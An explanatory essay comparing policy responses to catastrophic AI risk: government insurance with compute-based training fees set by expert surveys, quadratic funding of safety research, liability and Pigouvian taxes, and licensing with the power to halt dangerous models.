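A company that couldn't cover $10 billion in damages from an accident may still be able to pay $100 million in advance. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers against disasters and charge them a fee for each training run. Joining would be compulsory for anyone training a model with more than a set amount of effective computing power (the number of operations, adjusted for better algorithms).

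A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the federal government has for years made insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants a similar exercise for severe AI risks. To estimate how likely each kind of disaster is, Trout would survey experts regularly, perhaps every year. Developers would have to answer too, but most respondents would be independent.

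Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

Score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

If the group predicted that 20 per cent would answer "1 in 100,000" and 30 per cent do, that answer scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41. An expert who holds a view tends to think it is more common than other people think it is, so she expects her honest answer to score best. This holds only if she expects most of the others to be honest.

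Developers would want to understate the risk because they pay the fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. But those answers would still affect its competitors' fees, which would give it a reason to exaggerate the risk. Independent experts would have to outnumber developers by enough to make such distortions unimportant. The method also rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so experts who sincerely made the same mistake could still earn money for it. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

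The fee would follow from the survey. In this invented example, the only disaster is one that does $10 trillion of harm.

| Computing power | Experts' estimate of the risk | Fee for the training run |
|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10m |
| 10 times the threshold | 1 in 100,000 | $100m |
| 100 times the threshold | 1 in 10,000 | $1bn |

A developer could lower its fee by training a smaller model, or by funding research that made experts less worried about large ones. It would get no discount for guarding its model better than a competitor with the same computing power. Trout himself criticises the government's old indemnity fees for nuclear plants because they depended on a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to take care in other ways. Fees based only on computing power would have much the same flaw. The survey could ask about each developer separately,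 but the experts would need to know far more about each company.

Trout would use some of the money for safety research. Such research helps every developer, so each would rather let the others pay for it. Under a method called quadratic financing, developers choose which projects to support, and the government adds enough to bring each project's funding to:

Total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each c is one developer's contribution.

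| Contributions | Total funding | Added by the government |
|---|---|---|
| One developer gives $4m | $4m | 0 |
| Two give $2m each | $8m | $4m |
| Four give $1m each | $16m | $12m |

When four developers give equal amounts, an extra dollar from one of them adds about four dollars to the project. If all four benefit equally, each receives a quarter of the benefit, so a developer gains from giving more as long as each extra dollar spent on the research is worth more than a dollar to the group. But a developer could cheat by disguising one $4 million gift as four gifts of $1 million, which would get $12 million of public money for its favourite project. Trout says the programme would need defences against fraud and collusion.

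### Whether the fee insures anyone

Like an insurance premium, Trout's fee would buy a promise of payment, but only for disasters that the government could survive and afford. If a developer with $200 billion caused $300 billion of harm, the government could plausibly cover the remaining $100 billion. It would struggle to cover $10 trillion, about a third of America's yearly economic output, and would pay nothing after a general collapse or human extinction.

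Trout acknowledges that governments too could not pay the damages from an existential catastrophe. He says the programme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm their activity imposes on others. For losses that nobody could repay, "tax" is the better description. Spending the money on research makes sense in that case, because a reserve would be useless after such a disaster.

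A tax can still make developers more careful. A guaranteed fee of $100 million has the same expected cost as a 1 in 100 chance of a $10 billion surcharge, but the fee doesn't depend on a smaller harm happening first, and many more companies could pay it. However, a developer pays the fee when it trains the model, so monitoring the finished model more closely doesn't lower it. If the government has also promised to pay the developer's damages, the developer has less reason to be careful than under ordinary liability. A second fee at release would help with this.

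Weil argues that taxes suit carbon emissions better than AI. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks. He told AXRP that if officials could measure each model's risk in advance, they could simply decide whether to allow the model. Trout replies that courts would estimate the risk badly too, and that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research.

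Both proposals could fail badly if the estimate were much too low. Suppose the experts say 1 in 100,000 but the true chance of the $10 trillion disaster is 1 in 1,000. The fee would be $100 million when it should be $10 billion, and a developer that expected to earn $1 billion from the model would go ahead. Governments can usually correct a tax once they see the damage, but after a disaster of this kind it would be too late.

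### The case for a licence

Sachs argues in Common Dreams that liability insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards. He concludes that the only instrument that works against catastrophic harm is regulation beforehand, through licences, independent testing before release, and legal authority to halt dangerous work. When the United States opened nuclear power to private industry in 1954, it required federal licences. Sachs says licensing made drugs, aviation and nuclear power safer without destroying those industries.

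Unlike a surcharge or a fee, the power to halt works even if the company has no money. But Sachs goes too far in calling regulation the only instrument, because Weil's and Trout's charges would also act before a catastrophe. And a licence prevents harm only if the regulator can recognise a dangerous model.

Suppose one model in 50 carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster and the others carry none. The expected harm again averages $100 million per model. A test that stops 80 per cent of the dangerous models prevents $80 million of expected harm for each model tested. If it also stops 10 per cent of the safe ones, it blocks 11.4 per cent of all models. Licensing would be worthwhile if each blocked model cost society less than about $700 million in lost benefits. A worse test, or a smaller expected harm, would lower that figure.

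Weil's main objection is that regulators know less than developers, and that nobody yet knows how to make very capable models safe. He thinks rules can enforce established precautions but do little to make companies look for better ones. This is a good argument against relying on detailed rules, but it is less convincing against the power to halt, because a regulator can have evidence that a model is dangerous without knowing how to fix it.

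Weil would combine a licence with insurance. The regulator would decide how much cover a model needed, and the developer could release the model if it found an insurer at an affordable price. No insurer could sell enough cover for a possible $10 trillion loss. The regulator would have to either demand full cover anyway, which would amount to a ban, or accept less and leave the worst disasters uninsured.

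Defenders of insurance generally make a more modest claim. Trout says liability and compulsory insurance cannot replace regulation, but can help with modelling risks and designing safer systems, which would make later rules easier to write. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argues that a mutual insurer would enforce standards, have developers review one another's incidents and pool safety research. This could reduce the risk of a catastrophe even if the mutual could never pay for one.

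Every approach is hard to enforce across national borders. Weil doubts that the United States could enforce a worldwide ban on the most capable models. Sachs answers that inspectors could check the few factories that make the most advanced chips and the huge data centres that training requires. Lawsuits face the same problem, because a foreign developer may ignore an American judgment. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce one another's judgments, but admits it may not be feasible.

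The two sides disagree less about which tools to use than about which should come first. Sachs wants licensed developers to have insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms. Weil accepts that direct regulation may be necessary for models released for anyone to download and for security against hackers working for foreign governments. But he would want any such law to state that it leaves liability intact, because judges sometimes treat compliance with safety rules as a replacement for liability.
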